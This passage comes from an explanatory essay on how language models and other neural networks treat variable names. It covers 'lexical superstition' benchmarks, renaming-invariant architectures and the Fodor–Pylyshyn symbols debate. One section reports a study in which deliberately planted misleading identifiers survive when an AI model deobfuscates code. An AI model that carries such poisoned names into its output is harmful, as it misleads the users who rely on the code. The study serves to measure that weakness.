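- With the misleading name `even_odd_count`, it wrote code to count the even and odd numbers.

They call this overreliance on names "lexical superstition". To see how common it is, they put the function and variable names from one program into another. A model then had to choose between a description of what the code did and a description of the program the names came from, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

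| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

Three of the four models did as well, or almost as well, without informative names, so they could work out what the code did from the rest of it. But when the names suggested a wrong description, these three models chose it for 21 to 27 per cent of programs. All four models are from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

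Shen and colleagues compared shuffled and misleading names in only one task, summarising code, and shuffling did less harm. They scored each summary by how much its wording overlapped with a human-written description. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 18.75 with the original names, 16.88 with shuffled ones, 14.97 with neutral ones and 12.76 with misleading ones. However, this measure favours shuffled names over neutral ones, because a shuffled program still contains the words that a good description is likely to use.

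### Do people make the same mistakes?

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, tested seven models on a task in which names are irrelevant. Given a short function and an input, a model must predict the exact output, which the code fully determines. The 20 functions came from an earlier study of 50 computer science undergraduates, so the models' results can be compared with the students'. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The table shows the three that did best on the original code.

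| Reader | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

As in Shen and colleagues' test, neutral names made almost no difference to the first two models, while misleading names lowered their accuracy by 10 to 12 points. Most of the first model's loss came from JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58 to 38 per cent, compared with 70 to 65 per cent in Python.

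Misleading names hardly affected the students overall, and the most experienced students did better with them than with the real names. Le and colleagues suggest that experts rely less on names and more on structure. That could explain why misleading names didn't hurt their accuracy, but not why it rose by 15 points. The rise may be due to chance. A score of 55.6 per cent could mean 15 right answers out of 27, for example, and a group drawn from 50 students can't have given many more answers than that.

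Le and colleagues also expected misleading names to make the models more confident in their wrong answers, but they found no consistent effect. Compared with neutral names, average confidence in wrong answers rose on 24 of 50 tasks and fell on 26.

The internal states of language models also suggest that the models can do without informative names. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, trained probes to detect what a variable does in a program, such as keeping a running total or holding the best value so far. They used five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and measured how often a probe ranked a variable with a given function above one without it, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Giving the variables neutral names lowered this figure by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to about 88 per cent. The score of a classifier that saw only the names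 fell from 60.2 to 49.2 per cent.

This average doesn't show how often individual verdicts changed. With a fixed cut-off between yes and no, renaming changed the probe's verdict on 10.8 per cent of the variables that had the function and 12.4 per cent of those that didn't. Vasson and colleagues left all the other names and the comments in place. As with any probe, the models may not use the information it detects when they answer.

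### Wrong names that a model keeps

Website owners sometimes obfuscate their code, which means making it hard to read without changing what it does. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, to make an obfuscated program readable again. The program simulated points that push each other apart. Before obfuscating it, he had renamed the repulsion setting to `attraction` and the damping setting, which slows the points, to `amplification`.

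The model kept `attraction` in the restored code in all eight baseline runs. In 15 of 17 runs that kept a wrong name, it still wrote a comment that described the operation correctly. Telling it to check the names failed in all nine runs that tried this, and one of the instructions included a warning that someone might have planted the names. Guzmán Lorenzo reports 12 failures out of 12 for such instructions, but three of those runs used the plain request to deobfuscate.

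Changing the task had much more effect. When he asked the model to write a fresh implementation from scratch, it kept `attraction` in one run out of five and `amplification` in none. A second program, which finds the shortest path through a grid, gave similar results. In single trials on readable code, the model corrected wrong names without being asked.

The model may have treated deobfuscation as translation, in which the right name is whatever the original code used. In that case, keeping `attraction` would be faithful rather than mistaken. But this doesn't explain why the model kept the name after being told to check that each name matched the mathematics.

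The other names in the program mattered too. The model kept `combustion` as the name for repulsion in all five runs when the other settings also had unrelated names. When all the settings had names from engineering, it replaced them with the right ones every time. Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that the model may detect whether the names as a set belong to another subject, but the evidence comes from two programs and a few runs per condition. He also scored the comments himself, knowing which names were wrong.

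### When is it reasonable to rely on a name?

Names in real code are usually informative, so a reader who ignored them would lose evidence. Suppose a program calls a function whose code isn't shown, and without its name, the function is equally likely to return a mean or a median. If 60 per cent of functions that return a mean have "mean" in their name, compared with 2 per cent of those that return a median, the name `mean` makes a mean 30 times as likely as a median. A model that gave the same answer for `mean` and `func0` would be making a mistake here.

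A function's name shouldn't affect a model's answer when the rest of the input settles it, for example when the code is shown and clearly computes a median. Le and colleagues' task gives enough information to settle the answer, so the points that models lost to misleading names there are errors. The unfinished function that GPT-3.5-turbo completed left the answer open, because Shen and colleagues withheld the description of the problem. The name was one of the few clues left, and even a careful programmer might have guessed that `even_odd_count` should count something.

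Planning puzzles can also meet this test. If a prompt defines every action in full but calls picking up a block "attack", the definitions determine what the action does, so the word "attack" should make no difference.

Shen and colleagues also tested cases where the answer is easy to work out without the name. They chose 317 variables whose type, such as number or list, was clear from the surrounding code, and asked three models to identify the type. GPT-3.5-turbo was right 90.5 per cent of the time with the original name, 88.3 with a neutral one and 89.0 with a name that suggested a different type. None of the three models did significantly worse with either kind of new name. So models don't always follow a misleading name, and they seem to follow it more when the answer is harder to work out from the code.

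Content other than names can also affect a model's answers when it shouldn't. *Embers of autoregression* tested GPT-4 and other models of its time on tasks such as decoding a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Shifting the letters back works for any message. But a model trained to predict text is also influenced by how likely the message is, which can help it decode an ordinary sentence and mislead it on an odd one.

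Training a model to ignore names can make it worse at summarising code with informative names. When Shen and colleagues trained CodeT5, a small code model, to summarise programs with neutral names, its score on misleading names rose from 11.69 to 14.95, but its score on the original names fell from 22.64 to 20.85. Training on an equal mixture of original and neutral names avoided this loss and raised the score on neutral names from 16.75 to 19.28. However, the score on misleading names was only 12.34, so the model had learned to summarise code without informative names but was still misled by names that conflicted with the code.

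## Can indifference to names be built into a network?

Shen and colleagues made CodeT5 less dependent on names by changing its training data. This approach is the easiest because it doesn't change the network's design, but it offers no guarantee for names or programs outside the training data. Other methods give each token a new random vector in every text, or hide the tokens' identities from the part of the network that learns the rules. Işık and Li's Symbol-Invariant Transformer goes furthest, because they can prove that it is invariant to renaming.

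### Changing the names during training

The simplest kind of data augmentation renames the variables in each example at random. Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2025), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, used it as a baseline for their method. In one task, a network had to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula. Each time a formula came up in training, they gave its propositions new names and changed the answer to match, so "a or b" might become "g or c".

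Every name then eventually fills every role. But each name still has its own row in the embedding table, and training can only make the rows behave alike on the versions it samples. With ten names, a formula with five propositions has 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 versions. In temporal logic, training was only long enough to cover about 50 versions of each formula.

A more radical method changes what the words mean. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small transformer on 100,000 episodes, each with its own miniature language. One episode might contain these examples:

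```
dax → RED     wif → GREEN     dax fep → RED RED RED
wif fep → ?
```

The answer is GREEN GREEN GREEN. In another episode dax might mean GREEN, or "repeat three times", so the network can't store its meaning in the weights and has to infer it from the examples that come with each question. If we exchange dax and wif throughout an episode, the answer stays the same, so it is invariant in the strict mathematical sense.

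Lake and Baroni also used the method on SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates instructions such as "walk twice" into actions such as WALK WALK. In one test, the training data contain "jump" only on its own, and the network must translate instructions like "jump around right twice". An ordinary transformer got 99.27 per cent of these wrong. When Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words between episodes, the same kind of transformer got 0.22 per cent wrong. On COGS, a benchmark in which a network translates sentences into logical formulas, the error rate for new words and word combinations fell from 6.08 to 0.87 per cent.

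However, the network got every item wrong when SCAN required longer outputs than in training, and when COGS used new sentence structures. Shuffling meanings trained it to treat words as replaceable, which doesn't help with a longer sentence. The network also cannot output a symbol outside its vocabulary.

### New vectors for every text

In Lazić and colleagues' experiments, resetting the embeddings during training helped networks to handle new symbols. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, took this idea to its limit by drawing new random embeddings for every training text. A token has the same vector throughout one text and a different one in the next. They call a model lexinvariant if

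$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = p(\pi(x_1),\dots,\pi(x_n))$$

for every one-to-one exchange π of the tokens. Such a model considers "a big banana" exactly as probable as "e cop cekeke".

A model like this can still predict English, because it can infer which token is which from how the tokens repeat. Huang and colleagues give the example of a language with only two sentences, babbbb and ababab. After "aba", the text could be the second sentence or the first with its letters exchanged, so a and b are equally likely to come next. After "abab", only the second sentence fits, because exchanging the letters would give "baba" and no sentence starts that way, so the next letter must be a. Huang and colleagues prove that for any language, the predictions of an ideal lexinvariant model approach those of an ordinary one as the text gets longer, though a larger vocabulary requires more text.

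The trained models had 150 million parameters. After 511 characters of text, the lexinvariant model had a perplexity of 3.38, compared with 2.00 for a standard model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap shrank much more slowly, since few tokens occur more than once in a text of that length.

In return, the lexinvariant models were much better at handling arbitrary symbols. In one task, the prompt listed pairs such as A→2 and C→4 and then asked for the partner of one symbol. With the larger vocabulary, Huang and colleagues report 92.10 per cent accuracy for a lexinvariant model and 21.45 per cent for a standard one trained on the same text. But a model that has to infer every word's meaning anew from each text can't use much knowledge of the world, and they consider full lexinvariance impractical.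 As a compromise, they also tried randomising about a fifth of the tokens, which improved results on a collection of reasoning tasks somewhat more often than it harmed them.

The invariance holds only for the average over all possible random vectors. For any single draw of these vectors, renaming may still change the model's output.

Işık and colleagues randomise only the tokens that are supposed to be interchangeable, and only part of each. The embedding of variable i is

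$$e_i = (\alpha,\ \beta_i),$$

where α is a learned vector that all variables share and βᵢ is a random vector that changes at every training step. The first part marks the token as a variable, and the second distinguishes it from other variables. Digits and operators have ordinary learned embeddings, with zeros in place of the random part. Adding a variable only requires drawing another random vector. Because the output layer uses the same table, a new variable also avoids the problem of output weights that training has only ever pushed down.

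Using this method, Işık and colleagues trained a network on strings with up to 20 different symbols, and it perfectly copied strings with 160. They also trained networks on logic formulas with at most five propositions and tested them on formulas with up to ten. The networks got 90.76 per cent right in temporal logic and 77.70 per cent in propositional logic. This was better than augmentation, but somewhat worse than a standard transformer trained on formulas with up to ten propositions. The two parts of the embedding have to be of similar size. Without the step that equalises them, accuracy fell to 29.53 and 14.12 per cent.

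The answers still depended heavily on the random vectors, so the network had not become indifferent to names. On formulas with ten propositions, alpha-covariance was 28.34 per cent in temporal logic and 20.75 per cent in propositional logic, only slightly above the 25.57 and 19.83 per cent achieved with augmentation. Many formulas have several right answers, so some of the inconsistent answers were probably correct.

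### Keeping identity away from the rules

Random vectors make it useless for a network to memorise a token's embedding. Another approach is to hide the token from the part of the network that learns the rule. *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) does this with a two-column memory and a recurrent network, called the controller, that never receives the images. One column stores the images as vectors from an encoder, and the other stores keys, which are vectors the controller produces. When a new image arrives, the memory compares it with the stored images and sends the controller a key weighted towards the best match, along with a number for how close the match is.

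Their images were characters, but the syllables "ga ti ga" will do as an example:

| New item | What the controller receives | What the memory stores |
|---|---|---|
| ga | Nothing | ga with key 1 |
| ti | Key 1, poor match | ti with key 2 |
| ga | Mostly key 1, good match | ga with key 3 |

The controller would receive almost the same input for "wo fe wo", so whatever it learns about ga and ti also applies to wo and fe.

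Webb, Sinha and Cohen tested this network on four tasks, including a version of the ABA task from the infant experiment. They used 100 images and kept up to 95 out of training, or 98 when the task was only to tell whether two images were the same. On images it had never trained on, the network was at least 95 per cent accurate in all four tasks. None of the other designs they tried, including a transformer, could do this when training used so few images. The results depended partly on a step that rescales the image vectors within each problem.

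The separation isn't quite complete. How well two images match depends on their vectors, so the controller could receive a different signal for two similar characters than for two dissimilar ones. The tasks were also easier than completing "wo fe", because the network chose among numbered options instead of producing an image. Webb, Sinha and Cohen leave open whether this strict separation limits the rules that the network can learn. Adding 3 and 4, for example, requires knowing more than that they are different.

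The Abstractor, which inspired Yang and colleagues' account of symbol abstraction heads, brings the same separation to transformers. Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, changed what an attention head copies. Let A_ij be the weight that position i gives to position j, and x_j the vector for the token at j. The two kinds of head then compute

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_j A_{ij}\,W x_j \qquad\qquad \text{Abstractor: } \sum_j A_{ij}\,s_j.$$

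Instead of copying information about the token, which W extracts from x_j in an ordinary head, the Abstractor copies s_j, a learned vector that contains nothing about the token. In the simplest version, according to the review *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023), s_j represents only the position j. The tokens affect the output only through the weights A_ij, which depend on how the tokens compare with each other.

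Altabaa and colleagues found that Abstractors needed far less training data than standard transformers on purely relational tasks. But renaming leaves the output unchanged only if it leaves all the comparisons unchanged. With ordinary learned embeddings, x might resemble y more than it resembles z, so replacing z with y could change the output.

### One stream for each name

A few designs guarantee invariance to renaming. One is the transformer for code that Ankner, Renda and Carbin built in *Renamer* (2023). On a processor-simulation task, its error was 24.79 to 52.8 per cent lower than an ordinary transformer's. Işık and Li note that this work did not consider adding new names after training, which their own design allows.

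The Symbol-Invariant Transformer has no embeddings for individual variables. Its table has a row for each fixed token, such as "and" or 1, plus one row that means "this variable" and one that means "some other variable". The network makes a separate copy of the input, called a stream, for each variable. Take the formula "a and not b", which the network reads with the operators first, as "& a ! b":

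| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | & | a | ! | b |
| **Stream for a** | & | THIS | ! | OTHER |
| **Stream for b** | & | OTHER | ! | THIS |

The right answer is "a 1 b 0", meaning that a is true and b is false. The network finds it as follows:

1. Each stream goes through self-attention separately, using the same weights as every other stream.
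2. The network combines the streams into one sequence. At "&" and "!", it averages the vectors from the two streams. At a's position it takes the vector from a's stream, and at b's position the one from b's stream.
3. Each stream attends to this combined sequence. Without this step, a stream in a formula with three variables would have no way to tell the two OTHERs apart except by their positions.
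4. After several such layers, a decoder with the same streams writes the answer one token at a time. Each stream gives a score to every fixed token and to THIS. The network averages the scores for fixed tokens, but takes a's score from the THIS in a's stream and b's score from the THIS in b's stream.

Suppose that for the first token of the answer, a's stream gives THIS a score of 5 and the digit 1 a score of 1, while b's stream gives them 3 and 2. The combined scores are 5 for a, 3 for b and 1.5 for the digit, so the network writes "a". This a then becomes THIS in a's stream and OTHER in b's, and the network goes on to the next token.

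Exchanging the names changes the input to "& b ! a". The stream for b is now "& THIS ! OTHER", which was the stream for a, and a has b's old stream. The network does the same calculations as before, so the scores are now 5 for b, 3 for a and still 1.5 for the digit. It therefore writes "b", and if the original answer was right, the full answer becomes "b 1 a 0".

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let H be the list of streams and π a reordering of it. An operation P that treats each stream separately with shared weights satisfies P(πH) = πP(H), because the result for each stream doesn't depend on its position in the list. The combination step G satisfies G(πH) = G(H), because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, and the vectors for variables move with their streams. Reordering the streams that enter a layer therefore reorders its results in the same way, and the same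 holds for a stack of layers. At the output, each variable takes its score from its own stream, so the scores move with the names. This gives M(f(x)) = f(M(x)), the equation for renaming invariance.

The proof also covers names that never occurred in training. "& p ! q" produces the same two streams as "& a ! b", and training on any variable updates the same THIS row. This removes both obstacles that Marcus's argument still posed for transformers, at the embedding table and the output weights. It doesn't ensure that the network can handle more variables than it trained on, because it then has to combine more streams than it did in training.

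### What the guarantee achieves

To test the design, Işık and Li renamed the propositions in the training data so that the order in which they first appeared in an answer was always the same. A network can easily learn a shortcut from such data, such as starting every answer with the proposition a. They then tested the networks on formulas with the usual mixture of names.

| Method | Correct, propositional logic | Alpha-covariance, 5 propositions | Correct, temporal logic | Alpha-covariance, 5 propositions |
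|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41.57% | 10.65% | 34.13% | 40.91% |
| Augmentation | 93.85% | 93.23% | 97.96% | 98.86% |
| Shared-plus-random embeddings | 93.25% | 92.98% | 95.94% | 98.29% |
| Symbol-Invariant Transformer | 98.03% | 100% | 98.24% | 100% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from augmentation, which requires no new architecture. Guaranteeing invariance adds about four points in propositional logic and almost nothing in temporal logic. But with a tenth of the original training data, the Symbol-Invariant Transformer got 70.43 per cent right in propositional logic. Augmentation gave 57.48 per cent, below the standard transformer's 63.26.

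The network scored 70.43 per cent with an alpha-covariance of 100 per cent, so it was consistent under renaming even when it was wrong. In propositional logic, by contrast, GPT-5.2 gave right answers that depended on the names.

After training on formulas with at most five propositions, the network also did well on longer formulas with up to ten. It got 95.05 per cent right in propositional logic, where it beat even a standard transformer trained on formulas with ten. In temporal logic it got 90.47 per cent right, about the same as the other methods. Işık and Li think the difficulty there is reasoning about time, not keeping track of how propositions relate. However, they chose which attention steps to include using validation formulas with ten propositions, so the design was based partly on the kind of data it was supposed to generalise to.

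Removing the combined sequence (steps 2 and 3 above) lowered these scores to 72.35 and 84.13 per cent. When the decoder could attend only to the encoder's combined sequence and not to the matching separate streams, accuracy fell to 28.51 and 20.93 per cent. The decoder then could not reliably match its streams to the variables in the input.

An existing transformer can be converted instead of training a new one. Işık and Li used the old embedding of a as the THIS row and that of b as the OTHER row, kept the remaining weights, and trained the network for five more passes through the data. The converted networks got 71.35 per cent right in propositional logic and 85.88 in temporal logic on the formulas with up to ten propositions, which the original networks couldn't process. On formulas with five, accuracy fell from 95.57 to 90.55 per cent in propositional logic and from 97.96 to 95.12 in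 temporal logic. The converted networks had no combined sequence, because the originals had no weights for it. The originals were small networks for a single task, so this doesn't show that the method would work on a large language model.

### What the guarantee costs

Attention in S streams of length L takes on the order of S × L² steps, S times as many as in an ordinary transformer. This is manageable with ten propositions. The average time per formula rose from 3.38 to 5.13 milliseconds as the number of propositions grew, and memory use rose from 1.9 gigabytes with five propositions to 3.9 with ten. Işık and Li expect the method to need too much computation for programs or proofs with hundreds of variables.

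The network also can't introduce a new name, because it creates streams only for variables in the input. That rules out some ordinary code, such as the usual way of swapping the values of x and y using a third variable (t = x, x = y, y = t).

Part of this problem comes from the equation itself. If neither t nor u appears in the input, swapping them leaves the input unchanged, so the equation requires the output to stay the same too. But any output that contains t would change. A deterministic model that satisfies the equation exactly can therefore never choose a new name when more than one is available. A lexinvariant language model avoids this by giving all unused names the same probability and drawing one at random. Işık and Li suggest keeping a reserve of streams for new names. These streams would all start identical, so the network would need some arbitrary way to pick one.

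Finally, somebody has to declare in advance which tokens are interchangeable. This is easy for propositions in logic but harder for program variables. Işık and colleagues give the example of two variables called "electricity bill" and "water bill". Even if a program treated them the same way, a network that ignored their names would lose information that a reader needs. In ordinary language, hardly any words are interchangeable the way a and b are.

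## Are these mechanisms symbols in the classical sense?

The design of the Symbol-Invariant Transformer guarantees that it treats all variable names alike. The mechanisms found in trained networks do so only to some extent, and people disagree about whether that is enough to call them symbols. The usual standard comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which began the dispute. Most current positions accept part of its argument and reject the rest.

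### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Classical symbol systems explain this. If both thoughts consist of the same parts, and the same rules put them together, a mind that can form one can form the other.
3. A network may lack such parts and rules, and then it could be systematic only by accident. If it has them, it implements a classical system.
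4. Networks therefore either fail to explain thought or merely show how a physical system can run symbols. In neither case are they a rival theory of the mind.

In support of the first step, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare learning a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like that, and Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that animals don't either. For example, they think an animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

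Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system classical if its complex representations contain simpler ones as parts and its operations respond to that structure. For example, a machine could write expressions on a tape and have a rule for getting from "P and Q" to P. The expression "A and B" contains "A", and the rule works whatever P and Q are. A network with one node for "A and B", another for "A", and a connection between them can draw the same inference, but its first node has no part that means A. Someone could just as easily wire a network that simplifies statements with three or five parts but not those with two or four. Fodor and Pylyshyn want to know what mechanism prevents such gaps, so it isn't enough to reply that real networks happen not to have them.

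Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the dispute couldn't be about whether to have structured representations, since many network researchers had tried to build them. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) mentions several networks meant to meet the challenge, but says it was generally unclear whether they did. This is partly because of the dilemma in step 3. *Systematicity redux* says that a network that explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to one.

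The second step is weaker than it looks, because a classical grammar can also fail to be systematic. If its rules allow "John" only as a subject and "the girl" only as an object, it generates "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Classical architecture makes systematicity easy but doesn't guarantee it. Neither do attention heads, which also make it easy but still have to learn a general rule.

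Another of the paper's arguments does not apply to transformers. Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that adding tape gives a classical machine more memory without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the network. But a transformer that reads a longer text gets more residual stream vectors while its weights stay the same.

### What a symbol has to do

Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, together with the idea of a variable, gives four requirements:

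| Requirement | Example | Do trained networks meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A symbol is the same in every context | "John" means the same as subject and as object | Approximately |
| Operations depend only on form | "P and Q" gives P, whatever P is about | Approximately, with clear exceptions |
| Symbols recombine freely | Any name can fill any role | Mostly for new combinations, sometimes for new roles; hardly tested in language models |
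| A variable can take any value | x can stand for something that has never come up before | Often for familiar tokens, usually not for untrained ones |

A classical symbol is the same in every context. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe how a network could fail this requirement. It might have one feature for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved", with no more in common than either has with a feature for "has a handle". McCoy and colleagues tested for this by leaving pairs of fillers and roles out of their formula, and most of their networks passed. A sum of vectors still arguably lacks parts in the classical sense, because a name and its role share the same units, whereas we can point to the "A" on the tape. But Fodor and Pylyshyn mainly require that the structure cause the behaviour, and interventions that change one term of the sum suggest that it does. A more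 serious problem is that function vectors for the same relation were nearly unrelated when the format of the question changed.

In a classical system, operations depend only on form. Trained networks clearly break this rule in places. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect a classical mind to use one kind of process for all inferences of the same logical type. Because of its line-1 shortcut, Wu and colleagues' network fails on some short programs but solves others of the same length, much like an imaginary network that can handle three or five parts but not two or four.

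**Free recombination.** Small networks have both passed and failed role-reversal tests. Few common words can be used to run such a test on a language model trained on ordinary text.

The requirement that a variable can take **any value** is stricter than anything Fodor and Pylyshyn ask for. They say systematicity concerns grammar, not vocabulary, since someone can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". A classical machine can't read a symbol outside its alphabet either. So a model that can't use a token with an untrained embedding fails Marcus's test, which concerns inputs outside the training space, but not Fodor and Pylyshyn's. The failure also matters less in practice, because a language model can usually spell an invented word using familiar tokens.

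### Must symbols be innate?

Yang and colleagues think each side was partly right. They agree with the classicists that human-like reasoning needs some form of symbol processing, but think networks can learn it, so it need not be innate. The point about innateness is directed at Marcus and others, not at Fodor and Pylyshyn, who say in a footnote that classical architecture implies nothing about what is innate.

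The conference version of the paper, *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), strengthens the first half of the claim by suggesting that networks can acquire these abilities "only" by developing their own symbol processing. The evidence doesn't establish this. The heads and the ability were merely correlated across the 13 models tested, and the small transformers in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* solved a similar task with only the first of the three stages. The rest of their method could also be called symbol processing, but if every mechanism that generalises counts as symbolic, the claim no longer rules out any alternative.

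It is also unclear how much the networks learned from scratch. Yang and colleagues point out two useful features built into transformers, which compare tokens directly by matching queries with keys and keep the information used to find something separate from the information they retrieve. But a perceptron without attention learned to apply a shared signal to many tokens, so these features may not be essential, at least for choosing between two patterns.

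The amount of data is a bigger problem for the claim about people. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn language from 10 to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions. Models trained on human amounts are much less impressive. Yang and colleagues' findings show that a learner with enough data can do without innate symbols, but children may need them because they hear too little language to learn symbols from it.

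### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths and colleagues draw on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. To explain how birds fly, we can study aerodynamics, which describes what any wing has to achieve, or feathers and muscles. Similarly, logic can specify which conclusions follow from which premises without being the procedure that people use to reach them. Griffiths and colleagues think symbols are most useful for describing the problem, while networks give an increasingly complete account of the procedure.

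Their main argument is that networks now do things that once seemed to require symbols. For example, in one study about 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. If networks without symbols can do this, people's ability to do it is no longer good evidence that they have symbols in their heads.

That argument assumes that the networks have no symbols. If Yang and colleagues are right, the old inference from behaviour to symbols may be sound and may apply to networks as well. Griffiths and colleagues leave room for this, saying that defenders of symbols need either new evidence or a better understanding of how networks produce such behaviour by implementing symbols. Two of these colleagues, McCoy and Webb, have published evidence towards such an understanding.

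They also answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about what makes networks systematic. Networks become systematic by learning to approximate language, mathematics and computer code, which are all symbolic systems. But people invented these systems, so explaining the systematicity of human thought by them alone would be circular. It also wouldn't explain why animals think systematically, if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that they do. A better answer might be that the world itself is systematic. For example, squares are sometimes above triangles and sometimes below them, and an animal can see both. So far there is little evidence that this is enough. Griffiths and colleagues report that networks trained on child-sized data, or on video filmed from a person's point of view, do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

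### Is it merely an implementation?

Smolensky and colleagues write that the success of transformers contradicts decades of critiques of neural networks, but they explain it with ideas from symbolic AI. Their hand-built network runs a production system, a set of if-then rules used in symbolic AI. If trained networks work similarly, symbolic theory was right about the computation, and the hand-built network shows how vectors can carry it out.

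Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept all of this. They had no principled objection to treating networks as a theory of implementation, and they noted that their opponents agreed networks could implement classical systems.

Researchers still disagree about whether the network would be *merely* an implementation of a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn draw a comparison with the VAX, a computer of the time. Electrical activity runs through nearly the whole machine at once, but most of its programs run one step at a time, and someone who wants to understand a program can ignore the electricity. Trained networks seem different, because their vectors help explain which errors they make, such as a vision model's confusion of objects that share features. A theory stated only in terms of symbols and rules would leave these errors out.

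The idea that vectors and symbols are rivals was once popular among deep-learning researchers too. In his Noema essay *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus recalls that the deep-learning pioneers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton hoped in 2015 to replace the manipulation of symbolic expressions with operations on large vectors. Tensor products combine the two by using vector operations to manipulate symbolic expressions.

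### Do learned approximations fall short?

Marcus argues for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he says he has tried for thirty years to reconcile neural networks with the symbolic tradition, which he describes as using symbols and variables to stand for abstractions.

Marcus's recent evidence is mostly about performance. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a 2026 experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of blocks one at a time. With three blocks, a hybrid system with a symbolic planner succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the best purely neural system. With four blocks, which were new to the hybrid, it succeeded 78 per cent of the time and the neural systems never did. Marcus acknowledges that the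 hybrid was built for this purpose. The experiment shows the value of a good planner, but the neural systems may have failed for reasons unrelated to variables.

Mathematics is a harder case for Marcus. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote in October 2026 that OpenAI's new results might be a step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs. The following month, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing", but gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance, Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics.

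Lean can reject a proof that confuses two variables, but the model still has to write a proof that passes. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't use variables at all. They are compatible with the weaker claim, which Yang and colleagues could accept, that models use variables unreliably and need a checker to catch the mistakes. None of these posts discusses the binding mechanisms inside the models.

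Some AI researchers reject Marcus's remedy. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, as saying that adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element "is probably a mistake". His view doesn't conflict with Yang and colleagues' findings, since nobody added symbols to the models they studied.

### Can "approximately symbolic" be refuted?

Nearly everyone in this dispute grants that trained networks are approximately symbolic. That claim could become unfalsifiable, because people can credit every success to the symbols and blame every failure on the approximation.

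Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a related worry in 1988. Smolensky had proposed that a symbol's content is only roughly the same from one context to the next, and they called this little more than hand-waving. "Turtles are slower than Ferraris" follows from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" because "slower than" means the same thing each time. It isn't enough for the relations in the two premises to be similar in that both are transitive. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but nothing follows about turtles and Ferraris from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris".

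However, physical variation alone doesn't make a symbol inexact. The voltages in a computer vary slightly, but each circuit treats anything near the high level as a 1 and passes on a clean 1. The symbols are exact because later steps ignore the differences. The test for a network is therefore whether later steps ignore the token information that remains in a role signal. When Wessel moved role signals between prompts, using different tokens made the transfer no less effective in Llama but considerably less effective in Gemma and Qwen. By this test, Llama's signal for that task is closer to a real symbol than theirs.

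The claim that a network is "approximately symbolic" also has to specify how large the errors should be, and on which names or chain lengths, to be testable. Suppose each step of dereferencing works 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent. A chain of 13 steps would then come out right about 88 per cent of the time, and a chain of 100 steps only about 37 per cent. A network that restored a clean symbol after every step could keep the error per step so small that long chains would be nearly as reliable as short ones.

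### Are people any more exact?

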